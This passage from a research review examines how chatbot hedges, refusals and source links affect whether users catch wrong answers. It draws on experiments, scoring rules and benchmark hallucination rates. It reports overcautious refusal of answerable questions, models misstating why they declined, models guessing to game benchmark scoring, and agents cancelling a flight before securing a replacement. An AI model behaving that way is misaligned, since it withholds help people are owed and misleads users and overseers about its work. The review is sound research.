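Hedges also made people less likely to accept right answers. When the system was right, first-person hedges lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, and impersonal hedges lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. This loss is easy to justify when half of the answers are wrong, but hedges placed without regard to accuracy become harder to justify as chatbots improve. If a chatbot got 95 of 100 answers right and put an impersonal hedge on all of them, its users would, at these rates, lose about 11 right answers and avoid less than one error, compared with no hedges. With first-person hedges, they would lose about three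 right answers and still avoid less than one error.

### Whether caution makes a chatbot seem honest

People may not read a chatbot's caution as honesty. Kim and colleagues found that hedging made no significant difference to how trustworthy people considered the system, and that first-person hedges made people less willing to use it. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged because it couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few gave reasons that fit trying to seem honest, such as a wish to "appear thoughtful" or protect its credibility.

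In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had people play the word game Codenames with an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty did best on every measure, including trust and people's results, whether the AI was accurate or not. A moderately cautious manner can therefore win more trust than an assured one even when the AI doesn't deserve it. The extra trust didn't obviously harm people, since their results were also better. But a word-association game, where every clue is open to interpretation, isn't a close match for a question with one right answer.

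In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. One respondent gave the clearest statement of how apparent honesty can increase trust, commenting that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This single comment shows that the reaction exists, but not that it is common or outweighs the caution that a disclaimer produces in others.

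Studies that measure confidence in a particular answer have found the opposite. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of the explanations given with a model's answers. According to a summary by UC Irvine (2025), people were significantly less confident in answers with low-confidence wording than in those with medium-confidence wording, and were most confident in answers with high-confidence wording. Most people seem to treat a hedge as a real sign of uncertainty.

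Users could still come to see a chatbot as honest over weeks of use, and this may depend on how human it seems. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt, because users find these intuitive. Admitting doubt often makes a person more credible, so a close imitation might do the same for a chatbot. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, people who saw "I'm not sure" did not rate the system as more humanlike than those who saw no hedges.

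### Whether people stop noticing hedges

Short experiments can't show whether people grow used to hedges, because that takes long exposure. Kim's participants, for example, saw only four hedges each. In Biswas and Lin's large study of conversation records, hedges were associated with only slightly more checking. This could be because people had grown used to the hedges or because the hedges had never worked.

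Todkar suggests that people have learned to ignore banners above AI text, citing a survey in which people rated the influence of a top banner on their opinion of AI passages at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. But people who saw no disclaimer should have chosen 1, meaning no influence, so the result is better evidence of a problem with the question than of how people respond to banners.

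A comparison of languages offers better, though still indirect, evidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to answer exam questions and express their certainty. In Japanese, where speakers often use phrases like "I think" or "maybe" by default, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak, compared with about 4% in English. They then showed bilingual people the first words of an answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

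This fits the idea that people give less weight to a common hedge. But these people also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese, so the hedges can't explain the whole difference. Learning a convention over a lifetime is also different from growing tired of one chatbot's caveats.

Ignoring hedges may also be a sensible response to bad ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people given repeated experience with an AI learn to correct for confidence signals that are too high or too low, adjusting both their general trust in the AI and the weight they give its stated confidence. If a chatbot's hedges are unrelated to its errors, someone who learns this way will rightly ignore them. The remedy is then to hedge where errors are more likely, because making the hedges more prominent would only delay users in learning to ignore them. Chatbot users may learn more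 slowly than the study's participants because they get less feedback.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Misplacement is the only one of the four mechanisms with direct experimental evidence from an AI's worded hedges. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the wording of the hedges the same and changed only which answers had them. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has picked.

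In the experiment, 210 people in the UK took the place of the person giving instructions. They read the conversation up to one of the AI's messages, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one version of the messages, with 41 to 43 people per version. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

| Version of the AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
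|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description helped considerably because people could check it against what they had asked for, whereas a hedge gives them a reason to look harder.

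In the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves fell by only five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. No real chatbot can place hedges this well, because that would require it to identify which of its answers were wrong.

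The fourth version is more realistic. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its estimates were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on errors. Hedging at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all moves were wrong.

The results were correspondingly poor. Compared with people who saw the same descriptions without hedges:

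- on wrong moves with a hedge, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%
- on right moves with a hedge, it fell from 87% to 49%
- on wrong moves without a hedge, it rose from 56% to 62%

None of these changes is reliable on its own. The first was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The second is based on 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it or the third separately. Overall acceptance of right moves fell by about 18 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.09). The direct comparison between the two kinds of hedge provides stronger evidence. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong moves was significantly wider, by 27 points, with well-placed hedges than with the model's own.

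The rise from 56% to 62% is consistent with implied vetting but doesn't prove it. When the researchers placed the hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, apparently because people became more suspicious in general, as in Kim's experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that implied vetting has at most a weak effect over short periods, although neither can rule it out for people who use a chatbot every day.

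Bad hedges would probably do more harm with a more accurate AI. If this AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have accepted a right move or declined a wrong one on 75% of turns without hedges, but on only 59% with the model's own hedges. At the AI's actual accuracy, the two figures are close (56% and 54%) because there were so many wrong moves to decline. The experiment also used recordings, so participants' choices had no consequences, and participants might have been more careful in a live task.

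#### Calibration is not enough

A developer can make a model's confidence match its average accuracy without making its hedges useful. Across a larger set of 554 moves, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities implied 97% confidence, but it was right only 53% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues used a standard adjustment to lower its average confidence to 53%, which made the model well calibrated on average. But an AI that reports 53% confidence in every move is also well calibrated on average, and its user can't tell from those reports which moves to check.

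Hedges are useful only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.55 and 0.66 on this task. If the models hedged on the more uncertain half of their moves, the hedges would cover 57% to 68% of errors and 41% to 48% of right moves. Users who previously caught half of the errors, and who stopped checking unhedged moves, would have to catch 74% to 88% of the hedged errors to catch as many errors as before.

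The models became more uncertain when instructions were vague. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their uncertainty hardly rose. Typically, the models became nearly as confident in a lookalike as they had been in the right piece. This is bad for users because errors that closely resemble the right answer are also the hardest for people to spot.

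These scores come from one visual puzzle, so a chatbot may do better on factual questions. Developers can also try to improve the hedges through instructions. To match a model's wording to its internal confidence, *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts to make the model reflect on its confidence before each claim, or imagine that it has just made a damaging, overconfident decision. This can remove baseless hedges, but it can't produce a warning when the model is internally confident in a wrong answer.

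#### Marking individual words and steps

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so a hedge on the whole answer doesn't show users which claims are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested finer signals, in the form of colours, diagrams and percentages, on 192 people who answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. People may read these signals differently from words.

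Shading each word by its uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each step of the argument did not change agreement significantly, but people who saw it opened the AI's sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

More detailed information about uncertainty can therefore make people check less. One participant who saw the diagram said the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. The display may have made it seem that someone had already done the checking. This resembles implied vetting, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for that, and a thorough-looking display could reassure people even if it marked every claim as doubtful.

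### The case against confident wording

The evidence that hedges backfire is weaker than the evidence that confident answers mislead. In Kim's experiment, people without AI were right on 64.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, while people who saw its unhedged answers were right on only 33.0%. In the puzzle experiment, the original messages led people to accept 78% of wrong moves. A developer who removes hedges for fear that they imply the other answers were checked puts users back in these conditions.

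*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording raised people's trust even when the answer was wrong, while hedged wording lowered it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This experiment shows that wording uncertainty can help even when it isn't placed perfectly, but it measured people's beliefs about the answers and not how much they relied on them.

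Emphatic wording doesn't reliably show that an answer is correct. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o state its certainty, 11% of its strongly worded answers in English were wrong, as were 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller of two Llama models, the English figure was 38%. People chose to rely on strongly worded English answers 66% of the time. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate, Rathi and colleagues estimate that when GPT-4o used strong wording, people would rely on a wrong answer about 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese.

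Those products are not rates of overreliance as researchers usually define it. If 89% of strongly worded answers are right, a person who relies on them 66% of the time may be too cautious, depending on how serious a mistake would be and how long it takes to look up the answer. The models also date from 2024, and they expressed certainty only because the researchers prompted them to.

A less noticed result, but one more relevant to current chatbots, is that people relied on plainly worded answers ("The answer is...") even more than on emphatic ones. Toning down phrases like "I'm absolutely sure" would not be enough, because ordinary prose already sounds certain. Developers who want users to doubt an answer have to make the chatbot express uncertainty.

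On present evidence, hedging is better than uniform confidence when the chatbot is often wrong or its hedges are reasonably well placed. Hedging is most likely to do harm when a chatbot is usually right and hedges almost at random, because users then disregard many good answers to avoid a few bad ones.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both address uncertainty in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty when this would or should change what the user does. It should normally use everyday language, and give percentages if the user asks for them.

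The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has no such ranking. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. Both companies agree that a model should hedge selectively, but OpenAI's test is whether a hedge is useful to the user, while Anthropic's is whether it accurately reports the model's confidence. When a model is slightly unsure about something trivial, OpenAI's rule would usually leave the hedge out. Anthropic's standard of calibration favours some sign of doubt, although its warning about caveats favours omitting it.

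OpenAI's ranking doesn't measure how far apart its items are, and deciding when to hedge depends on those distances. Suppose a hedge does harm a when the answer is right, because the user may reject it, and prevents harm b when the answer is wrong. Hedging is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above a/(a + b). In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 when the answer was wrong, which puts the threshold at about 26%. For impersonal hedges it is about 43%. If using a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the thresholds fall to about 3% and 7%. These figures are only rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why a model should hedge at a much lower chance of error on a drug dose than on a film recommendation.

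Both documents judge a hedge mainly by the answer it belongs to. Implied vetting, apparent honesty and habituation depend on how hedges affect the way a user reads all the other answers, so a developer can't detect them by grading answers one at a time. The developer would need to compare users who see the model's normal hedges with users who see the same answers without any, over weeks of ordinary work, and count the unhedged errors each group misses.

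## Deciding when the chatbot should decline to answer

A hedged answer can still mislead a user who ignores the hedge. Declining to answer avoids this because it leaves the user no answer to act on. But a chatbot that declines when unsure will also withhold some correct answers, so its developer has to decide how confident it must be before it answers.

### Abstention and policy refusal

If a user asks for the dose of a drug and the chatbot replies that it can't answer, the user can't tell whether this is an abstention or a policy refusal. The model may have low confidence in its answer, or it may be able to give the correct dose but be following a rule against doing so.

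In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, OpenAI mixed policy enforcement with reducing overreliance. It wrote that one aim of its changes to the model was "to discourage users from disregarding the model's refusals", but the refusals it made stricter were policy refusals. OpenAI may have reasoned that users who can talk a model out of a refusal learn to treat refusals as negotiable. That is a good reason to enforce a policy consistently, but it has little to do with overreliance, which happens on questions the model does answer.

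Frequent policy refusals could make abstentions less useful. Someone who sees nine policy refusals for every abstention will probably assume that any refusal means the topic is sensitive, and may rephrase the question until the model answers. If the model had declined because it lacked the knowledge to answer, the answer it now gives is a guess. Biswas and Lin's conversation records suggest that users push back against refusals.

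The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to say why it is declining. Both "I don't know the dose" and "I'm not allowed to give doses" give the user a reason to look the dose up, but only the first is also a reason to be careful with the chatbot's other answers about that drug. OpenAI separated these reasons in the rubric it used to train GPT-4, but users benefit only if the reply makes clear which one applies.

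### Why models guess and how scoring can stop it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking a hard exam. If the exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student should never leave a blank, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training and most evaluations reward models in the same way, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. They want to change how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, because adding more hallucination tests would leave those incentives in place.

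The new scoring has to make a wrong answer cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it expects to gain nothing, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points, so it does better to decline.

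The size of the penalty determines how cautious the best strategy is. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 70% chance on each of 20 and a 30% chance on each of the other 20.

| What the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
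| Everything | 77 | 23 | 0 | 77 | 54 | 8 |
| Questions it is at least 70% sure of | 71 | 9 | 20 | 71 | 62 | 44 |
| Questions it is 95% sure of | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model does best by answering everything, including the 20 questions on which it is usually wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it should decline those 20. With a penalty of 3 points, it should also decline the questions it is 70% sure of, which leaves 3 errors instead of 23 but loses 20 right answers. No penalty will teach the model which questions to decline unless it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

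#### Choosing the threshold

How confident a chatbot should be before answering depends partly on how often users catch its errors. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, and that errors users catch do no harm. If users catch 70% of errors, a wrong answer does on average three times as much harm as a right one does good, so the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. If they catch only 40%, the ratio rises to six and the threshold to about 86%. So if people do check better chatbots less, those chatbots should be more confident before answering than their predecessors were.

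The decision to decline should also depend on how well people do without an answer, which can be roughly estimated from the medical questions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. On questions that the AI got wrong, people were right 33.0% of the time with its unhedged answers and 64.7% without AI, so declining would have raised their accuracy by about 32 percentage points. On questions that it got right, the overall scores imply that people were right 94.8% of the time with the AI and 83.7% without it, so declining would have lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Declining is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 11/(11 + 32), or about 26%. The model should answer when its answer is at least 74% likely to be right, which happens to be close to the threshold in the worked example. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious. It also assumes that people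 do as well after a chatbot declines to answer as they do without one, but a user who gives up in frustration may do worse.

The right threshold also varies with the question, but a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. An earlier method with the same aim failed because the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to the target. A developer who simply instructs a model to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore needs to test whether the instruction has any effect.

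### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At launch, the benchmark gave a model 1 point for a right answer, subtracted 1 for a wrong one, and gave nothing for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A 1-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. This scoring is better than rewarding every guess, but 50% is a low standard for legal or medical questions.

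The benchmark also produces a "hallucination rate", which is close to a guessing rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it, the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right. Besides the wrong answers, those questions include the ones it declined or answered only partly. In October and November 2026, the company reported these rates:

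| Model | Reasoning effort | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score on the benchmark, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). But only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong (12 out of 91), which is the figure that matters to someone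 deciding how carefully to check an answer.

A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also counts any wrong answer, whether the model was guessing or confident. A higher penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but confident errors need a different remedy.

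A model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The later rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but the two Astra figures may not be comparable because the company revised the benchmark in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

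### Declining questions the model could answer

A developer who measures only wrong answers may end up with a chatbot that declines far too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

Models may also decline because of how someone asks. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems that all had definite answers. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would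 use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the problems that the models had declined, the models got about 66% of them right. The researchers conclude that the models were imitating the appearance of caution. That is probably true in many cases, but the problems were true-or-false, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that knew the answers to a third of the problems and guessed the rest would also score about 66%.

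Whether the models declined too often also depends on how much harm errors do. With the option to decline, they gave about 20 fewer right answers per 100 problems, but also about 15 fewer wrong ones. If wrong answers carry no penalty, that is a clear loss. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the models' average score would rise from about 18 to 41. A better model would have avoided the same errors without losing so many right answers, but the excessive caution was still an improvement for users for whom mistakes are very harmful.

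The effect was weak on multiple-choice questions with four options, and in one family of models it was smaller in larger models. The three main models were small, cheap versions, so the strongest current models may be less susceptible. Ling and colleagues warn that a user who expresses doubt in a question could trigger the same behaviour, but they did not test this in ordinary conversation.

They also found that models can give the wrong reason for declining. When models were asked why they declined, their explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the problem had no answer. A chatbot's stated reason for declining may therefore mislead the user about whether an answer exists.

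When a chatbot declines to answer because it lacks information, the solution is to supply more. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a chatbot that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. AVA drafts an answer, measures how many of its claims the reports directly support and how far the sources agree, and says "I don't know" if either figure is too low. With a library of about 50 reports, it declined 40–70% of questions. In July 2025, its developers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without lowering the standard of evidence, and it then declined fewer than 10%.

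A developer can test a model for both excessive caution and excessive confidence by using pairs of nearly identical tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, such as booking travel or managing files. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task, but a single changed detail in the other means that it should stop or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pairs right. The best of the 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and models that were good at the tasks did not necessarily stop when they should have. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't book a replacement. A chatbot's developer could use the same method by pairing each answerable question with a version that lacks a necessary fact.

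### Whether declining makes other answers seem more reliable

If a chatbot sometimes says "I don't know", users might assume it is careful and stop checking the answers it does give, much as they might trust an answer without a hedge. OpenAI's concern about GPT-4's cautious manner would then apply to declining to answer as well.

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people draw this conclusion. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions, each with a reply from an AI. For one group, the AI answered every question. For the other groups, it declined to answer two or four questions, with or without giving a reason, such as that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated how accurate each answer was. In every group, half of the answers were false.

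People rated true answers about 0.8 points higher for accuracy than false ones on a five-point scale. These ratings did not differ significantly between the group whose AI sometimes declined to answer and the group whose AI never did. People also didn't think the AI that sometimes declined was more confident in the answers it gave.

The study's design made it hard for participants to see the AI as careful. The researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, so the AI was no more likely to decline when it would otherwise have been wrong. It also got half of its answers wrong, and participants recognised some of these errors, so it could hardly seem careful however often it declined. People might see a chatbot as more careful if it were nearly always right and occasionally said that it didn't know.

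A second experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this situation. The researchers analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI's advice and again afterwards. For 213 of them, the AI always gave advice. For the other 242, it declined to advise on two decisions, with the message "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged this to be useful, but they actually chose at random which decisions it would decline. All the advice it gave was sound.

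If declining to answer made the AI's remaining advice seem better, people should have become more confident in that advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found no significant increase in confidence among people who considered themselves experts. This agrees with the result for general-knowledge questions, even though the AI in this study was explicitly selective and all the advice it gave was good.

By contrast, when Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 of the more than 2,200 people who used AVA over five months, most took "I don't know" as a sign of honesty. One said, "It does not fabricate, that's the credibility of AVA," and added that AVA provides no data when it doesn't know. That is close to assuming that any answer it does provide must be right. Interviewees also said they checked its citations selectively, usually when a claim was surprising or contained a number, so they could easily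 miss an error that looked ordinary.

These findings may be compatible. A person can describe a chatbot as honest without rating any particular answer more highly. The interviewees had also used AVA for their own work, whereas the experiments lasted only about 15 minutes. But AVA linked each claim to a page in a World Bank report, and many interviewees already trusted the World Bank, so they might have trusted AVA as much if it had never declined. The interviewees were volunteers, some of the researchers had helped to build or run AVA, and nobody measured how many wrong answers its users accepted. The interviews are good evidence that some people draw this conclusion, but not of how common it is or whether it makes people miss more errors.

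### Effects on whether people take advice

Declining can change how often people follow an AI's advice, even if it doesn't make the advice seem better. In the last two decisions of the finance experiment, the AI advised everyone and always recommended a different option from the person's first choice. Wolczynski and colleagues recorded how often people switched, and compared the 115 people who had rated their own financial skill highest with the other 340.

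| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental effort reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Self-rated experts followed the advice 15 percentage points more often when the AI had sometimes declined. Other people followed it 5 points less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.016). People's beliefs about their skill seemed to matter more than their actual skill, since their initial accuracy did not predict how they would respond.

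The AI never gave bad advice here, so more switching was not overreliance. Each decision had two good options, so switching either improved a poor choice or replaced one good option with the other. For self-rated experts, who tend to reject good advice, the change reduced underreliance. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same willingness to switch could lead to more errors.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra switching was useful. Among self-rated experts, switching increased more when their first choice was poor than when it was good, although neither increase was significant (p = 0.055 and 0.21). The effect of declining on the odds of a right final answer was about 2.8 times as favourable for self-rated experts as for the others (p = 0.036). Because this compares the two groups, part of the difference may have come from the others following less good advice. The result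 also depends on two decisions from each of 115 self-rated experts.

Wolczynski and colleagues believe that constant advice tires confident people because they keep having to compare it with their own judgement. Among self-rated experts who had first chosen a poor option, acceptance of advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment when the AI always gave it, but held up when the AI sometimes declined. The measured difference in mental effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

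The comparison group's experience may also have contributed. On the two occasions when the AI would otherwise have declined, it told these people to switch to the alternative good option, even if their own choice was fine. Being told to change a good answer might put a confident person off further advice. The researchers found no sign of this when they compared people who had faced more disagreements with those who had faced fewer, but there were so few self-rated experts that the test could have missed it.

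A company that measures only average acceptance across all users could miss these effects, because they go in opposite directions. It should also know how many accepted answers were wrong before it treats a rise or fall in acceptance as an improvement.

### Users prefer a wrong answer to none

People dislike it when an AI declines to answer, which gives developers a commercial reason to let it guess. Satisfaction was about 3.8 out of 5 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones, and only 1.2 for refusals without a reason, as calculated from the averages that Nahar and colleagues report. People preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

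Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. Nahar and colleagues point out that such ratings would teach a model to guess, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks do the same. A developer can avoid this by having raters who know the right answer score accuracy separately from satisfaction.

When the AI declined only two of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.2 to 1.9. The improvement was small and not statistically significant when it declined four. The AI never cited a policy in its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if told that a rule prevented an answer.

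People disliked the refusals, but their overall opinion of the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. Average satisfaction was slightly lower when the AI declined two questions with a reason than when it answered everything (3.21 against 3.38), and the low ratings for those two replies account for the whole difference. People with a strong need for definite answers, however, preferred the AI that never declined. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a developer who gave them that AI would expose them to more errors that they wouldn't notice.

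A refusal can also send people to a less reliable source. One AVA user complained that they would just use Google if it kept saying "I don't know". Another found the phrase rude and wanted AVA to suggest a different question. Others rephrased their questions until they got an answer. This is fairly safe with AVA, which still requires evidence from the reports, but an ordinary chatbot may guess on the second or third attempt. Karnatak and colleagues recommend that a chatbot explain what it couldn't verify and suggest where to look next.

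### If users stop checking the answers they get

None of these studies measured whether people catch fewer errors when a chatbot sometimes declines to answer, and none tested this over months with answers that were occasionally wrong. But we can still work out how bad the effect would have to be to change when the chatbot should decline.

Suppose a chatbot declines to answer some questions, and users come to trust it so completely that they stop checking the answers it does give. They then miss every error that remains. They miss fewer errors than before only if the chatbot withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than users used to catch. This condition is easier to meet than the one for hedges, because users can overlook a hedge and use the wrong answer anyway, which they can't do if the chatbot withholds it.

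In the example with 100 questions, the model that answered only when it was 95% sure made 3 errors instead of 23, or 87% fewer. Even if users stopped checking its answers, they would accept more errors than before only if they had been catching more than 87% of the original 23, and few users are that careful. However, users would still have to answer the declined questions themselves, and they would get some wrong.

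The more often a model guesses, the less users can trust it to say when it doesn't know. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, so it withheld at most 41% of its potential errors. If users who had been catching half of the errors stopped checking because the model sometimes says "I don't know", they would miss more errors than before. With Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4%, far fewer errors would get through after the same change. These rates are for difficult factual questions, and a company would have to measure its own chatbot on the questions its users ask. It shouldn't advertise that the chatbot says when it doesn't know until it has established that the chatbot withholds more errors than users already catch.

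## Making answers easier to check

Even a chatbot that declines to answer when it is unsure will get some answers wrong, and its users have to find those errors themselves. Designers can make checking quicker, for example by linking claims to sources, or harder to skip, for example by asking people for their own answer first. Quicker checks are promising in theory because, under Lijo's formula, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the number that go unnoticed.

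### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most informative experiment on these two aids. In it, 308 people in the United States answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictitious chatbot, Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

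| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes spent when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, which isn't surprising because a language model can argue for either. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and these read much like the explanations for right answers. Several participants said that a one-line answer felt incomplete, so an explanation may reassure people regardless of what it says.

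People who were shown sources agreed more often with Theta's right answers and less often with its wrong ones, though they took about 30 seconds longer when Theta was wrong. They still agreed with 68% of the wrong answers. Many would have made the same mistakes without Theta, but the linked pages were generally accurate, so reading them could have corrected those mistakes.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who open sources and people who don't. People also spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with about one minute when they didn't.

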